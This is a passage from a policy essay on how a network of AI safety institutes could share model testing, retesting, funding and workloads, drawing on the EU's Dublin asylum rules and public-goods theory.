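| There is a specific reason to doubt a result | The second team retests that part, or another qualified institute if the doubt is about both teams | Unchanged during the retest |
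| The lead can't do one of its tasks | The second team takes over that task | The lead keeps the rest |
| The lead hides records, delays a warning or won't correct a serious error | The second team takes over as lead | Lost for the whole model family |

#### Who may retest, and on what evidence

After a release, any institute can retest the public version for any reason, as it can now, and should only have to tell the lead what it found. Before a release, access is scarce, so a member should give a specific reason for retesting. Good reasons would be that the lead tested the wrong version, that the second team got a different answer, or that the lead's scores are far below the developer's own.

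The Luxembourg court's threshold would be much too high here. Blocking a transfer leaves a person waiting and may give another state the whole claim, whereas a retest may take only a few days of two teams' time. A reasonable doubt about one result should be enough to justify a retest, even if nobody has shown that the lead's work is generally poor. The court's requirement that evidence be specific and up to date is more useful. It would exclude a complaint that a rival institute has a bad reputation, or one about a mistake it made two years ago.

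Whoever settles objections to the choice of lead would also decide whether the reason for a retest is good enough. If nobody decides within a working day, the retest should go ahead. In the three-week procedure, the lead sends its summary on day 13, which leaves too little time for a proper retest before release, so the second team should see the lead's logs while the lead is still testing.

*M.S.S.* also suggests a duty for the members that rely on a result. If an institute has good evidence that the lead's test was faulty, it shouldn't quote the clean report to its own government as if nothing were wrong. It should pass the evidence on to the other members, even if it lacks the money or staff for a retest.

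#### Who pays

The institute that runs the retest should normally pay for its own staff and computing, and the lead should pay for answering questions and correcting its records. Making whoever turns out to be wrong pay for everything would discourage small institutes from raising justified doubts, even though it sounds fairer. Instead of running a retest itself, a small institute could ask the second team to look into the problem. Retests also take up the developer's engineers' time, so before a release only one extra team should retest at a time.

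If the retest shows that the lead made a serious mistake, the lead could repay the cost, but one government may refuse to pay another for this. A more realistic penalty is for the network to consider the mistake when it makes its yearly list of institutes qualified to lead.

#### When the lead should lose its role

An institute shouldn't lose the lead over a single honest mistake if it corrects its report quickly. If it did, leads would have a reason to hide mistakes, and the members would lose an institute that already has the model and working tests. Hiding records or delaying a warning is worse, because nobody can then rely on the institute's next report either.

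Losing the lead also mustn't be an easy way for an institute to avoid unwanted work. According to *Procedural Limbo*, scholars have warned that Dublin's clause for systemic failure can reward a state for showing that its asylum system is deficient, because other states then have to take the applicants. An institute assigned a dull model might be similarly tempted to do the job badly. If it loses the lead for that reason, it should also be barred for a while from leading on more attractive models.

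### Whether free retesting would make the lead pointless

One objection is that a lead has little authority if any other institute can redo its work. A developer could still face ten testing teams, and the lead might be less careful if it expected others to check its results. Institutes could also keep retesting until one of them got the result its government wanted.

On the other hand, if nobody may retest the model, a weak institute's mistakes can affect everyone who relies on its results. The second team reduces this risk, but a member outside both teams may be the first to notice a problem that both missed.

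The Dublin system's sovereignty clause already gives states a nearly free choice to examine an asylum claim themselves. In 2024 they used it about 7% as often as they issued decisions on Dublin requests, which is some evidence that freedom to step in needn't overwhelm a system. But most governments would rather avoid examining asylum claims. Several institutes might be eager to retest a famous new model, while nobody volunteered for an obscure one.

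The objection is therefore strongest before a release, when every extra team takes up the developer's time and adds a risk of leaks. That is a good reason to require specific evidence at that stage. The objection is much weaker after the release, when the public version is available to everyone. The lead would still be needed then to negotiate access, pass on warnings and test the next update.

Before a release, though, a right to retest is of little use if a government keeps the other institutes from accessing the model, as the White House did with Britain's institute in September 2026.

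## Free-riding: leaving the testing to others

Even an institute with full access to a model may leave the testing to another. If Japan's institute will share its results with everyone, Canada's can read them for free and spend its budget on something else. But all ten members of the network can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody runs the test.

Economists expect free-riding with any public good, meaning something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. A street lamp is a common example. How serious the free-riding gets depends partly on how individual efforts combine.

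### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds of public good, and Scott Barrett applied the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Some public goods depend on total effort. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions helps the climate equally, whichever country does it. Others depend on the best single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe and the second-best attempt adds nothing. The third kind depends mostly on the weakest effort. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each household builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast, so the island floods if any one stretch is too low.

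Refugee protection depends mostly on the total effort of all states. Each person one state takes in is one fewer for the others, and no state could take everybody. Registering people at the border depends more on the state that does it least well, because people inside an area without internal border checks can travel on from whichever state didn't take their fingerprints.

The value of a shared test result depends mainly on the best single effort. If one institute shows that a model can help someone build a weapon, nine weaker tests that found nothing don't make the model any safer. Other testing still helps, since a second independent team catches some of what the best team missed, and native speakers testing in different languages each add coverage. A result isn't a public good until the institute shares it, because until then the institute can keep everyone else from using it.

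Incident reporting is harder to classify. For common problems, it depends on total effort, because every extra report improves the count, and a fault that appears in ten countries will be noticed even if three of them don't report it. But a rare and severe failure may appear in only one country at first. If that country's institute doesn't report it, the other nine can't make up for the missing warning, however good their own reporting is. Other governments most need to hear about these incidents, so incident reporting, like the sea wall, depends on every country doing its part.

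### A game with five states

Suppose a test costs 10, and each of five states values the result at 4. The result is worth 20 to them together, but a state that ran the test alone would lose 6, so none of them runs it.

If one state values the result at 12 instead, it gains 2 by testing alone, so it runs the test. The other four each get a result worth 4 to them without contributing. This is still free-riding, but it is fairly harmless as long as the tester shares what it finds.

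In the first case, a fee of 2 from each state would pay for the test and leave each state 2 better off. But each state would do even better if the others paid. The table shows what happens if the states still willing to pay split the cost.

| States paying | Cost to each payer | Payer's net gain | Non-payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | None left out |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
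| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | No test, so 0 |

Up to two states can refuse to pay and still get the result, because the other three would rather pay 3.33 each than have no test. A third refusal ends the testing, so each state wants to be among the first two to refuse. If more than two refuse at once, no state gets the result.

The states could agree to cancel the test unless all five pay. A state that refused would then lose 2, but it might not believe the threat, since the other four would still gain by running the test without it.

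A second test is harder to fund than the first. At the 30% miss rate assumed earlier, the first team catches 70% of dangers and a second independent team catches another 21%. If a test's value is proportional to the number of dangers it catches, a state that values the first test at 4 values the second at 1.2. Five such states would together gain 6 from the second test, which is less than its cost of 10, but ten would gain 12. Even the state that values the first test at 12 would value the second at 3.6. So a second test could be worth its cost to the network as a whole, although no member would come close to paying for it alone.

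### Whether states free-ride on refugee protection

Suhrke (1998), in *Burden-sharing during refugee emergencies*, set out to explain why governments had some success sharing burdens in defence and the environment, but much less with refugees. According to *Refugee Protection as a Public Good* (2024), a literature review, Suhrke was the first to describe refugee protection as a global public good. A state that takes in people fleeing a war helps to keep order and stability, which benefits all states, but it carries the burden itself. Other states therefore have a reason to do less, and refugees get too little protection.

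The standard theory also predicts that small states will free-ride on large ones, as seems to have happened with military spending in NATO. Thielemann and Dewan (2006), in *Why States Don't Defect*, tested this on 15 rich countries between 1994 and 2002 and found the reverse. To estimate how many people each country took in, they multiplied its asylum applications per 1,000 inhabitants by the share it accepted, then added the refugees it resettled. The Netherlands and Switzerland took about 1.4 people per 1,000 inhabitants a year, the United States 0.37, Germany 0.19 and Japan almost none.

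Larger countries did more than their share of peacekeeping. Thielemann and Dewan suggest that states specialise in what they can do most efficiently, with some sending troops to contain a conflict and others sheltering people who flee it. A state that looks like a free-rider on one task may therefore be contributing a lot to another.

The measure understates Germany's contribution, though. Germany received about 101,000 applications a year, the most of any country in the sample, and more per person than Britain or Canada. It ranks low because it accepted only about 16% of claims, but a government also has to house and interview the people it later rejects. It is also unclear whether this was an exchange. Large states may have sent peacekeepers for their own reasons, regardless of what the Netherlands did about refugees.

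Later research mostly treats refugee protection as a mixture of public and private benefits. The 2024 review counts the legitimacy of the international order as a global benefit and security as a mainly regional one, while reputation and economic development mostly benefit the host state. One study it cites found that states that had received more Syrian refugees also gave more money to support Syrians in camps near the war, presumably because they had more to gain. The review also criticises the theory for neglecting values. Countries more committed to redistributing wealth tend to accept more refugees, which a simple calculation of costs wouldn't predict.

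Lutz, Kaufmann and Stünzi (2020), in *Humanitarian protection as a European public good*, apply the idea to Europe, where open internal borders mean that asylum seekers refused by one state can soon turn to its neighbours. They report that tighter rules in one country reduce its own asylum applications and increase those next door. Yet they find no systematic evidence of a race to the bottom in asylum standards, so common rules and national habits may restrain free-riding more than the theory implies.

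### Why border states left people unregistered

The Dublin system made this worse by rewarding states for not registering people. A fingerprint record was the easiest way to prove that someone had entered irregularly, which made the border state responsible for their asylum claim.

Suppose 1,000 people land in Italy and want to travel on to Germany. Germany returns 10% of those whom Italy fingerprinted and 2% of the others (both figures are made up). Italy gets 100 people back if it registers everyone, but only 20 if it registers no one, which also saves it the work of registration. Lutz and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a formal game, in which the entry state does best by letting people through, the refugees by moving on, and the destination state by trying to send them back. The total cost is higher than if the entry state had handled the claims.

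In *We Need to Talk about Dublin*, Mouzourakis (2014) argues that states try to avoid responsibility under the Dublin rules because it works as a penalty for having let someone into the EU. Ireland, for example, demanded a DNA test before it would accept that an applicant had family there.

Registration rates in 2015 were very low. The table combines figures from the European Court of Auditors and a European Commission progress report (2016) with arrival counts from Biometric Update's *EU finds some countries not fingerprinting migrants and refugees, starts legal procedures*.

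| Period | Greece | Italy | Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2015 | No figure | About 60% | No figure |
| September 2015 | 8% | 36% | No figure |
| 20 July to end of November 2015 | 25% | 45% | 0.2%, from 16 September |
| January 2016 | 78% | 87% | No figure |
| Later in 2016 | Nearly all, from March | 97% for the whole year | No figure |

An Italian official told The Local that the European Commission's data were out of date and that Italy had identified 80% of asylum seekers since January 2015. The Commission took formal legal steps against all three countries in December, according to its *Implementing the Common European Asylum System* (2015).

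These rates fit the incentive explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the border states were overwhelmed. Greece was short of fingerprint machines, and the European Commission reported in early 2016 that an EU agency had ordered 90 more. The EU database received over 270,000 records of irregular entries in 2015, up from almost 107,000 the year before, according to eu-LISA, the agency that runs it.

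For Greece, the shortage of machines is probably the better explanation. Other states had largely stopped sending people back there after the court rulings of 2011, so fingerprinting people carried little risk for Greece. It fingerprinted about 900 of nearly 3,700 daily arrivals between July and November 2015, and over 1,500 of about 2,000 (78%) in January 2016, so the improvement wasn't just due to fewer boats. Croatia's 575 records for 340,000 people are much harder to explain by a shortage of machines.

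Italy and Greece improved after EU agencies sent staff and equipment to the main landing places and the Commission began publishing their rates. The auditors attribute Italy's improvement to the equipment and standard procedures. The legal action may have helped too, but everything happened at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate.

Lutz and colleagues point out that better registration didn't stop refugees from travelling on, because they still had their own reasons to go elsewhere. Similarly, AI developers can frustrate an agreement among institutes that gives them nothing they want.

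### Why institutes compete for some tests

Governments avoid asylum claims but compete for early access to models, as the US did in September 2026, because early access has benefits that other governments don't share. A government with early access can start protecting its systems sooner, and its institute gains testing experience that others can't get from reading its reports, as well as a reputation that helps it recruit.

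In the game, a state like this values the test at 12, so it will test a famous new model without being persuaded. The larger risk is that it won't share the result, leaving the other states with no result to use.

Thurnherr gives reasons why the American and British institutes might still share their software, standards and lessons on how to build an institute. More institutes could then do useful research, which would benefit the two leaders. Shared standards would also make it harder for developers to move to a country with weak ones.

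### The work that institutes may leave to each other

Nobody seems to have studied free-riding among AI safety institutes. Members of the network voluntarily contributed translations, test tasks and staff to its joint exercises. This looks like the specialisation that Thielemann and Dewan describe. A small institute that grades answers in its own language isn't free-riding just because it runs no cyber tests. But those contributions were fairly small, and they gave the institutes experience and some publicity. Four kinds of work offer less experience and less publicity.

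Institutes may free-ride on each other's retesting after minor updates. Suppose a retest uses resources worth 3 units and is worth 0.5 units to each of the network's ten members. It is worth 5 units to the network, but no member would do it for its own benefit alone. A lead institute that had agreed to retest might still rerun the automated tests and skip the slow ones that need people.

Gaps in testing are also likely for models from outside the network, especially open-weight ones. Institutes can't gain early access by testing these models, so one that waits a week may get another's results without doing the work. Someone will probably test the best-known Chinese models anyway, because the US government has political reasons to examine them. A less famous model, or one from a country without an institute, could easily go untested.

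An institute can easily neglect to publish its results because it already has its answer when the test ends. A report that others can rely on takes more staff time to write, may expose the institute's mistakes, and mostly benefits its readers.

Incident follow-up probably has the biggest gap between its value to everyone and its value to whoever does it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that preparing for AI failures benefits many people, while the burden falls on those who have to slow development, limit a release or keep staff on standby. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped investing when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. Institutes have the same difficulty because they don't know whether there will be another incident or how large it would be.

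The fingerprint evidence suggests that reporting an incident should never commit an institute to doing or paying for the work that follows. If the first institute to report an incident automatically had to investigate it, an institute could save itself a month's work by not recording a minor case.

### Paying for the neglected work

**Membership dues** are the simplest remedy. Ten members could each pay a tenth of the cost of a test. Poorer members would have to pay less, and any member could stop paying without breaking a law. The amounts also have to be large enough to matter. Thielemann and Dewan report that Britain spent almost €30,000 per asylum seeker in 2002 and received just over €100 per application from the EU's refugee fund. A payment that small was unlikely to change what Britain did. A testing fund could be more useful for its size, because it would pay only for work that no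 institute had volunteered to do.

Developers could instead pay a fee for each new version, which would rise with the amount of retesting, so that the company that created the need for a test would cover its cost. The fees should go into a common fund rather than to the lead institute. Otherwise, developers would favour the cheapest institute, and institutes would depend on money from the companies they are supposed to judge.

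**Developer fees** are easy to avoid while testing is voluntary, because a company can refuse the test. Open-weight developers outside the network would have even less reason to pay. A government that made testing a condition of selling in its market could collect a fee, but neither Britain nor the US plans to do that. For now, the fees would mostly come from companies that already cooperate, and charging them could make them less willing to do so.

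A third option is to give **results only to contributors**. This changes the game more than the other remedies do. A state that refuses to contribute 2 gets nothing instead of 4, so contributing becomes the better choice whatever it expects the others to do, provided that the test goes ahead. This option is also practical because an institute's report can be withheld, unlike regional stability, which benefits even a neighbour that took in no refugees.

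The objection is that this would shut out the countries least able to pay. People in Kenya face the same dangers from these models as people in Britain. Warning Kenya would take the other members almost no money or effort, though it would add some risk of leaks. Countries that have no large AI companies also get little of the profit from these models, so it seems unfair to charge them for learning about the dangers. Excluding them could hurt the contributors too. An attacker could use unprotected computers in one country to reach others, and a government that never receives warnings has little reason to send any.

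The network could keep the incentive to contribute by giving contributors a place on the testing teams, a say in which models to test, and early access to the full logs. But severe warnings and a plain summary of each result should go to every member, and to other affected countries where possible. Some details about weapons or cyberattacks would still have to stay secret, but they should be withheld only for security reasons, under rules that are the same for all members whether or not they can pay.

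Contributions also needn't be in money. The fraud tasks that Kenya's institute wrote for the July 2025 exercise should count.

Institutes could reduce free-riding by pledging tasks in advance. Each January, one institute could promise to retest one family of models within ten working days of an update, while another promised to test new open-weight models in Chinese. Everyone could then see which tasks nobody had taken, and the fund could pay for those. Thielemann and Dewan warn that schemes which make every state contribute in the same way can discourage specialisation and reduce total contributions. Pledges avoid this because members choose different tasks.

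They do have to be specific. An institute's promise to "support follow-up work" is about as vague as the principles EU states adopted in 1995 for distributing refugees. Germany had proposed a formula in 1994 based on population, territory and wealth, but other governments objected. They agreed instead on voluntary principles such as a "spirit of solidarity", with no numbers. According to Thielemann and Dewan, no state invoked these principles, or the emergency procedure that went with them, during the Kosovo crisis.

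Mengesha proposes a stricter system for AI emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. Those who failed to act when their own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Companies might agree in return for lighter regulation or access to public computing, both of which Mengesha suggests. Governments are less likely to post a bond that other governments could keep, so a public record of kept and broken pledges is more realistic for institutes.

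The members could also tie dull tasks to attractive ones. Mouzourakis describes how border states accepted the Dublin rules as part of a larger bargain that included EU money, shared border agencies and free movement for their citizens. Support for such bargains can fade. Greece voted against the 2013 version, but the other states no longer needed its consent. The network could keep its bargain smaller and renew it each year. An institute that wanted to be the second team on a famous American model would also take on, say, four routine retests. If it skipped them, another institute would get the next place.

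## Measuring and correcting uneven workloads

Even if every institute kept its pledges, one could have far too many models to test while another had almost none. The proposed criteria make this likely, because they rank the developer's home state near the top and most leading developers are American. The Dublin system has a similar weakness, since its criteria depend on an asylum seeker's relatives, papers and route and do not account for how many claims a state already has.

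### Whether Dublin evened out asylum claims

Evidence conflicts on whether the EU's Dublin rules made the distribution of asylum claims fairer. In 2016 the European Commission concluded that the rules did little to change the distribution. States sent away about as many people as they received, and five states received 70% of first-time claims in 2014. But *Towards a fairer EU asylum policy* (Trauner, Stutz and Lutz, 2025) studied about 260,000 transfers between 2008 and 2024 and found that they mostly made the distribution fairer, with fair transfers outnumbering unfair ones by roughly 2.5 to 1.

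The measure starts from each state's fair number of claims, given its size and wealth. Broadly, a transfer is fair if it moves someone from a state with more than its fair number to a state with less, and unfair if it goes the other way. Many transfers are neither, such as those between two states that both have too many claims.

The two findings are compatible, because transfers could mostly go in the right direction and still have almost no effect on the totals. Trauner and colleagues also found that most transfers left the imbalance between states as it was, so fewer than 130,000 can have changed it. At 2.5 to 1, there would be at most about 56,000 more fair transfers than unfair ones over 17 years, or 3,300 a year. In 2025 alone, about 669,000 people asked for asylum in the EU, according to *How EU countries watered down 'solidarity' plans to relocate asylum seekers* (Genovese, 2026).

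Transfers went in the right direction because border states examined fewer claims than the rules assigned to them. Many people travelled on and applied in countries like Germany, and most attempts to send them back failed. Italy could be responsible for many claims on paper while examining fewer than its size and wealth would suggest. In that case, a transfer from Germany to Italy was fair. If states had carried out every transfer, Italy might have passed its fair number, and further transfers there would have been unfair. Trauner and colleagues warn that their result describes a system that states only partly applied, and that it varies by country and period.

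The Commission's 70% figure is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks, because a perfectly proportional system would also put about two-thirds of claims in five states. Under the formula the EU now uses, the five largest fair shares (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) add up to 67%. The shares were somewhat different in 2014, when Britain still took part. The problem that year was that the top five included Sweden, whose fair share is now under 3%.

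AI safety institutes could misread their own workloads in the same way. If an overloaded lead institute quietly skips some of its tests, the imbalance will look large when measured by models assigned but small when measured by tests completed, so the network would need to record both.

### How the 2026 solidarity mechanism works

The Commission's 2016 proposal would have automatically required other states to take some of the asylum seekers from any state that had a disproportionate number. The EU eventually adopted a solidarity mechanism that governments negotiate every year.

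The Commission first decides which states are under migratory pressure. For 2026 it named Greece, Spain, Italy and Cyprus. It then proposes a pool of help, and each state's fair share of the pool depends half on its population and half on its GDP. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025), a state can choose between three kinds of contribution, which the law treats as equal in value:

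- It can relocate asylum seekers from a state under pressure and examine their claims itself.
- It can pay. The pool's minimum size is 30,000 relocations and €600 million, which works out at €20,000 per person.
- It can provide other support, such as staff or equipment, and put a value on it in euros.

A state can also use a responsibility offset, where it takes over the asylum claims of people who are already on its territory but are another state's responsibility, so nobody has to move. If Germany does this for people who came through Italy, it can subtract them from the relocations it owes.

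Offsets may bring Italy little relief, though. Germany's attempts to transfer asylum seekers there almost always failed in 2024, so Italy would mostly be losing responsibilities it wasn't fulfilling. The asylum seekers would benefit, because Germany could examine their claims without waiting for a transfer to fail. Trauner and colleagues worry that offsets could help some states at the expense of others, since the reform has no general fairness principle for deciding which shifts of responsibility to encourage.

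### How 30,000 relocations became 1,283

States never agreed to relocate the annual minimum of 30,000 people in 2026. In November 2026, Euronews' *EU migration pact delivers just 1,283 asylum relocations in first year* (2026) compared that year's relocations with this minimum, which would put them at about 4%. The table uses a presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025), and the final *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2642* (2025) to show how the relocation number shrank.

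| Stage | Relocations | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a full year | 30,000 | |
| Reduced for a late start | 16,685 | The scheme covered only the 203 days from 12 June |
| Reference number agreed | 21,000 | More people arrive in the second half of the year |
| Help that states had to deliver, with money converted at €20,000 per person | About 12,700 | Some states were exempt or pledged nothing |
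| Pledged as relocations | 8,878 | Other states chose to pay or send support |
| Reported for 2026 | 1,283 | States could use offsets |

The help that states had to deliver fell short of the reference number by about 8,300 relocations, or their value in money. The largest part, about 5,200, was the fair shares of the four states under pressure, which didn't have to fulfil their pledges even though the total included them. Spain, for instance, pledged €42 million that it would not have to pay. Exemptions for states that had faced heavy migration in recent years, such as Poland and Austria, removed another 2,500. Hungary and Slovakia broke the rules most openly by refusing to pledge anything, but this accounted for only about 560.

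Of the 18 states that owed help, seven pledged relocations and nine offered only money or other support. Germany and France made 89% of the relocation pledges. In June, Genovese reported that Germany was expected to use offsets and had made agreements with Greece and Italy. A diplomat said France was taking the same approach. If both countries offset all their pledges, only 962 relocations would remain. That fits Genovese's forecast of fewer than 1,000 physical transfers, which turned out to be slightly low.

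The 1,283 relocations are 6% of the agreed reference number and 14% of the relocations that states pledged. The 14% figure is the best measure of how many people moved as promised, but it doesn't show that states broke their promises, because they could also fulfil them through offsets. Euronews describes the 1,283 both as delivered and as still to come, so some may have been planned for the last weeks of the year.

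Governments disagreed about whether they were allowed to go below the legal minimum. The legal service of the Council of the EU thought they could, because the law also says the pool should reflect the needs the Commission identifies. Spain objected in a statement to the Council that the decision departed from the law. The decision passed with Hungary and Slovakia voting against and Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal and Spain abstaining, according to Agence Europe's *Written procedure adopting solidarity pool for 2026 closed despite Spain’s concerns*. Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, told Euronews in June that member states considered the amount sufficient for now.

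So far, a mandatory scheme hasn't clearly moved more people than a voluntary one. Under the earlier voluntary scheme, other states took 3,039 asylum seekers from Cyprus between June 2022 and June 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus leads EU migrant relocation programme* (2026). That is about 760 a year from one small country. But the mandatory scheme has run for only six months, and it also provides money.

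Home affairs ministers agreed on the 2027 pool on 3 December 2026. They restored the reference number to 30,000 but excused five states completely and reduced Bulgaria's contribution to 10 relocations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *EU cuts asylum relocation pledges, leaving frontline countries with less support* (2026) describes this as a cut. The total of about 11,000 relocations is more than the 8,878 for 2026, but it has to cover a full year. Relocation pledges fell from 42% to 37% of the reference number.

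### What the institutes have to work with

To share work fairly, the institutes need to know how much each can do. The figures that they and their governments publish are incomplete and often out of date.

| Institute | Money | Staff | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | More than 30 by December 2025 |
| US | Up to $10 million for 2024 | No comparable figure | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
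| EU AI Office | No comparable figure | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | No comparable figure |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Singapore | S$50 million in 2022, for the research centre that became the institute | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

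Britain's yearly budget is more than ten times Canada's average, but budgets are a poor guide to how much testing an institute can do. CAISI borrows experts from other American agencies, so its budget understates its resources, and France's institute draws on existing public bodies. The AI Office's staff also enforce the AI Act and promote AI in Europe. Test counts aren't comparable either, because Britain counts models and CAISI counts evaluations, and one model can go through several evaluations.

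A better unit would be the person-day, one day's work by someone qualified to test for a particular danger. Each institute could report once a year how many person-days it has for cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control, and record how many it spends on each model. Institutes wouldn't have to disclose salaries or total budgets. The figures would have to be separate for each danger, because a cybersecurity expert with spare time can't take over a biological test.

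### Twenty releases and four institutes

In this invented example, a network of four institutes, A to D, has a total of 2,400 person-days a year. Twenty models are due for release, and each takes 100 person-days to test. Developers in A's country make 14 of them, developers in B's and C's countries make one each, and the other four come from countries outside the network. A's position is a little like CAISI's.

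| Institute | Person-days | Releases by home developers | Load under a home-state rule | Load under a capacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 14 | 117% | 83% |
| B | 800 | 1 | 12.5% | 83% |
| C | 300 | 1 | 33% | 83% |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0% | 83% |

Under a home-state rule, A has more work than it can do, D has none, and nobody tests the four models that come from outside the group. A rule based on capacity assigns all twenty models and loads each institute to the same share of its capacity, about 83% (2,000 ÷ 2,400).

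That equality can't be fully achieved in practice, because B would have to test 6.67 models and D 0.83. The nearest whole numbers are ten models for A, seven for B, two for C and one for D. D would then spend its entire year on one model and have no time left if anything went wrong.

The capacity rule also takes work away from the institutes that know the models best. A gives up four of its 14 cases, and the four outside models go to institutes that haven't tested them before. If each of these eight cases takes an extra 25 person-days for a new access agreement and new tests, the total rises by 200. B's load rises to 106% and D's to 125%, so both are overloaded despite the rule. Half of the extra work is needed to test the outside models at all, but the other half comes from moving cases away from A.

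It would take less work to let A keep as many of its home models as it can handle, which is 12. B would add five of the remaining six to its own, and C would add one. The loads would be 100% for A, 91% for B and 75% for C. D could grade answers in its own language or rerun simple tests. A would have no spare capacity, but moving even one more model would push another institute over its limit.

The institutes should transfer whole model families rather than single versions, preferably at the end of a lead's term. When a developer releases a new version every ten weeks, a two-year term covers about ten versions. If B takes over the whole family, the extra 25 person-days are spread over those ten versions and add only 2.5 to each. If B takes over a single version and A resumes with the next, the network spends all 25 person-days on one test, and A has to work out what it missed.

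### Paying or lending staff instead of moving cases

The network could also leave all 14 home models with A and have the others compensate it. Suppose B tests three of the outside models and C tests one. The four institutes then do 2,100 person-days of work, including the extra 25 for each of those outside models. The next table compares each institute's work with its proportional share based on capacity, and prices the difference at an invented £800 per person-day.

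| Institute | Work done | Work owed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 1,050 | Receives £280,000 |
| B | 475 | 700 | Pays £180,000 |
| C | 225 | 262.5 | Pays £30,000 |
| D | 0 | 87.5 | Pays £70,000 |

Filling A's shortfall of 200 person-days would cost £160,000, which the payments more than cover. Cases also stay with the institutes that already know them.

Money doesn't immediately provide qualified testers, because new staff need training and perhaps security clearance. A payment in March won't help with a release in April. Payments are therefore much more useful for a predictable imbalance, such as A's 14 home models, than when three developers announce releases in the same week.

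Lending staff is faster. The EU already does this for asylum. In autumn 2025 its asylum agency had 770 people working in the four states under pressure, including 464 in Greece, according to the Commission's proposal for the 2026 pool. B could send three cybersecurity testers to A for a few weeks. They would use A's existing access to the model and take home some experience of testing it. This wouldn't work for the most sensitive tests if A's government refused to give foreign staff access. The visitors would also be part of A's team, so they couldn't serve as an independent second team.

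If D's staff have nothing to do, it should be able to contribute 87.5 person-days of useful work instead of paying £70,000. For institutes that do pay, the price has to be close to the real cost of testing. If it were half the real cost, every member would rather pay than test, and the network would have plenty of money but no institute willing to do the testing.

### Which sharing key to use

A sharing key is the formula for how much work each country owes. The example based it on the institutes' capacity, so no country would owe work its institute can't do. But a government would owe more if it expanded its institute and less if it neglected it.

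GDP reflects what a country can afford and is harder to manipulate, since governments publish it for many other purposes and wouldn't shrink their economies to save on AI testing. If costs were split by GDP, the US would owe nearly half, and the network would have to avoid counting France twice, once alone and once as part of the EU. The EU's asylum formula gives equal weight to population, which is reasonable when states have to find room for people. It would be unfair for AI testing, because on population alone Kenya would owe about nine times as much as Singapore.

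The number of **users** better reflects what each country has at stake. But a country can have many users and little money, and developers hold the user figures. User numbers are also a poor measure of who benefits from some tests, because a cyberattack can hit a country where few people use the model.

A key based on **developer revenue** would charge the countries whose companies profit. If every release in the example earned the same, A would owe 88% of the cost of the 16 home models, compared with 50% of all costs under the capacity key. The network would have to assign each company's worldwide revenue to the country where it has its headquarters. If it counted revenue where companies book their sales, a few countries with favourable rules could end up with a large share, as Ireland did with data protection cases. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since an open-weight model can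 spread widely and earn almost nothing.

It would probably be best to base each country's contribution on its GDP, with a reduction for poorer members, and to assign the work by capacity. A government then couldn't reduce its contribution by neglecting its institute. The EU's asylum system also separates how much each state contributes from who does the work, but it lets contributing states choose what kind of help to give, and most chose not to take in asylum seekers. In the AI network, the overloaded institute should first say whether it needs money, staff or someone to take over a model family. Other members should give money instead only if they can't provide what it asks for.

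### Whether rich developers' home states should carry the load

In the payment example, three countries whose developers made two releases between them send money to country A, whose developers made 14. Many people would find this backwards, because A's government collects taxes from those companies and its institute usually sees the models first. One could argue that A should test all 14 at its own expense and pay the others if it runs out of staff. Under that rule, A would pay £160,000 for the 200 person-days it lacks instead of receiving £280,000. The choice of key can therefore change the direction of the payments as well as their size.

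Charging the home state makes economic sense because it would probably test its own developers' best models anyway. If the other members paid, they would be buying something they could have had for free. Their money is better spent on work that nobody has a strong reason to do.

A home government that had to pay for testing every frontier model would have a reason to define "frontier model" narrowly, just as the Dublin rules gave border states a reason not to register people. It might also feel entitled to control work it had paid for, including which other institutes got access. And the rule would leave out models from countries outside the network, which have no home institute to charge.

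A reasonable compromise is for the home state to pay for the lead's tests of its own developers' models, while all members share the other costs according to GDP. The shared costs would include the independent second team, tests in other languages and all testing of outside models. In the example, testing the four outside models takes 500 person-days and would cost the members £400,000 in total. Sharing the cost of the second team matters most, because a team funded by the home government isn't fully independent of the lead.

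This would make the US pay most of the bill, because of both its developers and its GDP. The US government might refuse, and the other members would then have to decide whether to pay for more of the testing themselves or rely on whatever the US chose to share. Their decision would depend more on access than on money.

### When to correct an imbalance

Dublin III had an early warning mechanism for asylum systems under strain, but by 2016 no one had used it. Some governments told the Commission's evaluators that the conditions had never been met. Others said political agreement on when to trigger it was hard because there were no clear indicators of pressure. The 2026 mechanism is more specific, but governments still bargain over the amount every year.

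The AI network could avoid most of this bargaining by agreeing on a threshold in advance. Each January, the institutes would declare how many person-days they have for the year. If a lead's assigned models were expected to need more person-days than it had for the next quarter, the next new model family would go to the qualified institute with the lowest load. The overloaded lead would keep its existing families, so no running test would have to move.

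An institute might understate its capacity in order to avoid work. Keeping the figure fixed from January would at least stop the institute from suddenly claiming to be full when a dull model came up. The network could also use the figure to decide how many of the most sought-after models an institute could lead on or test as the second team, so an institute that understated its capacity would miss some of the work it wanted.

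The network should also calculate its pool of help more honestly than the EU does, counting only pledges from members that are neither overloaded nor exempt. At the end of the year, the coordinator could publish how much of the pledged help those members delivered. It should list separately any work an institute would have done anyway, such as retesting a model it already leads on. Otherwise institutes could use such work to meet their pledges, much as states can use offsets, without giving the overloaded lead any help.

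## Choosing who leads after an incident

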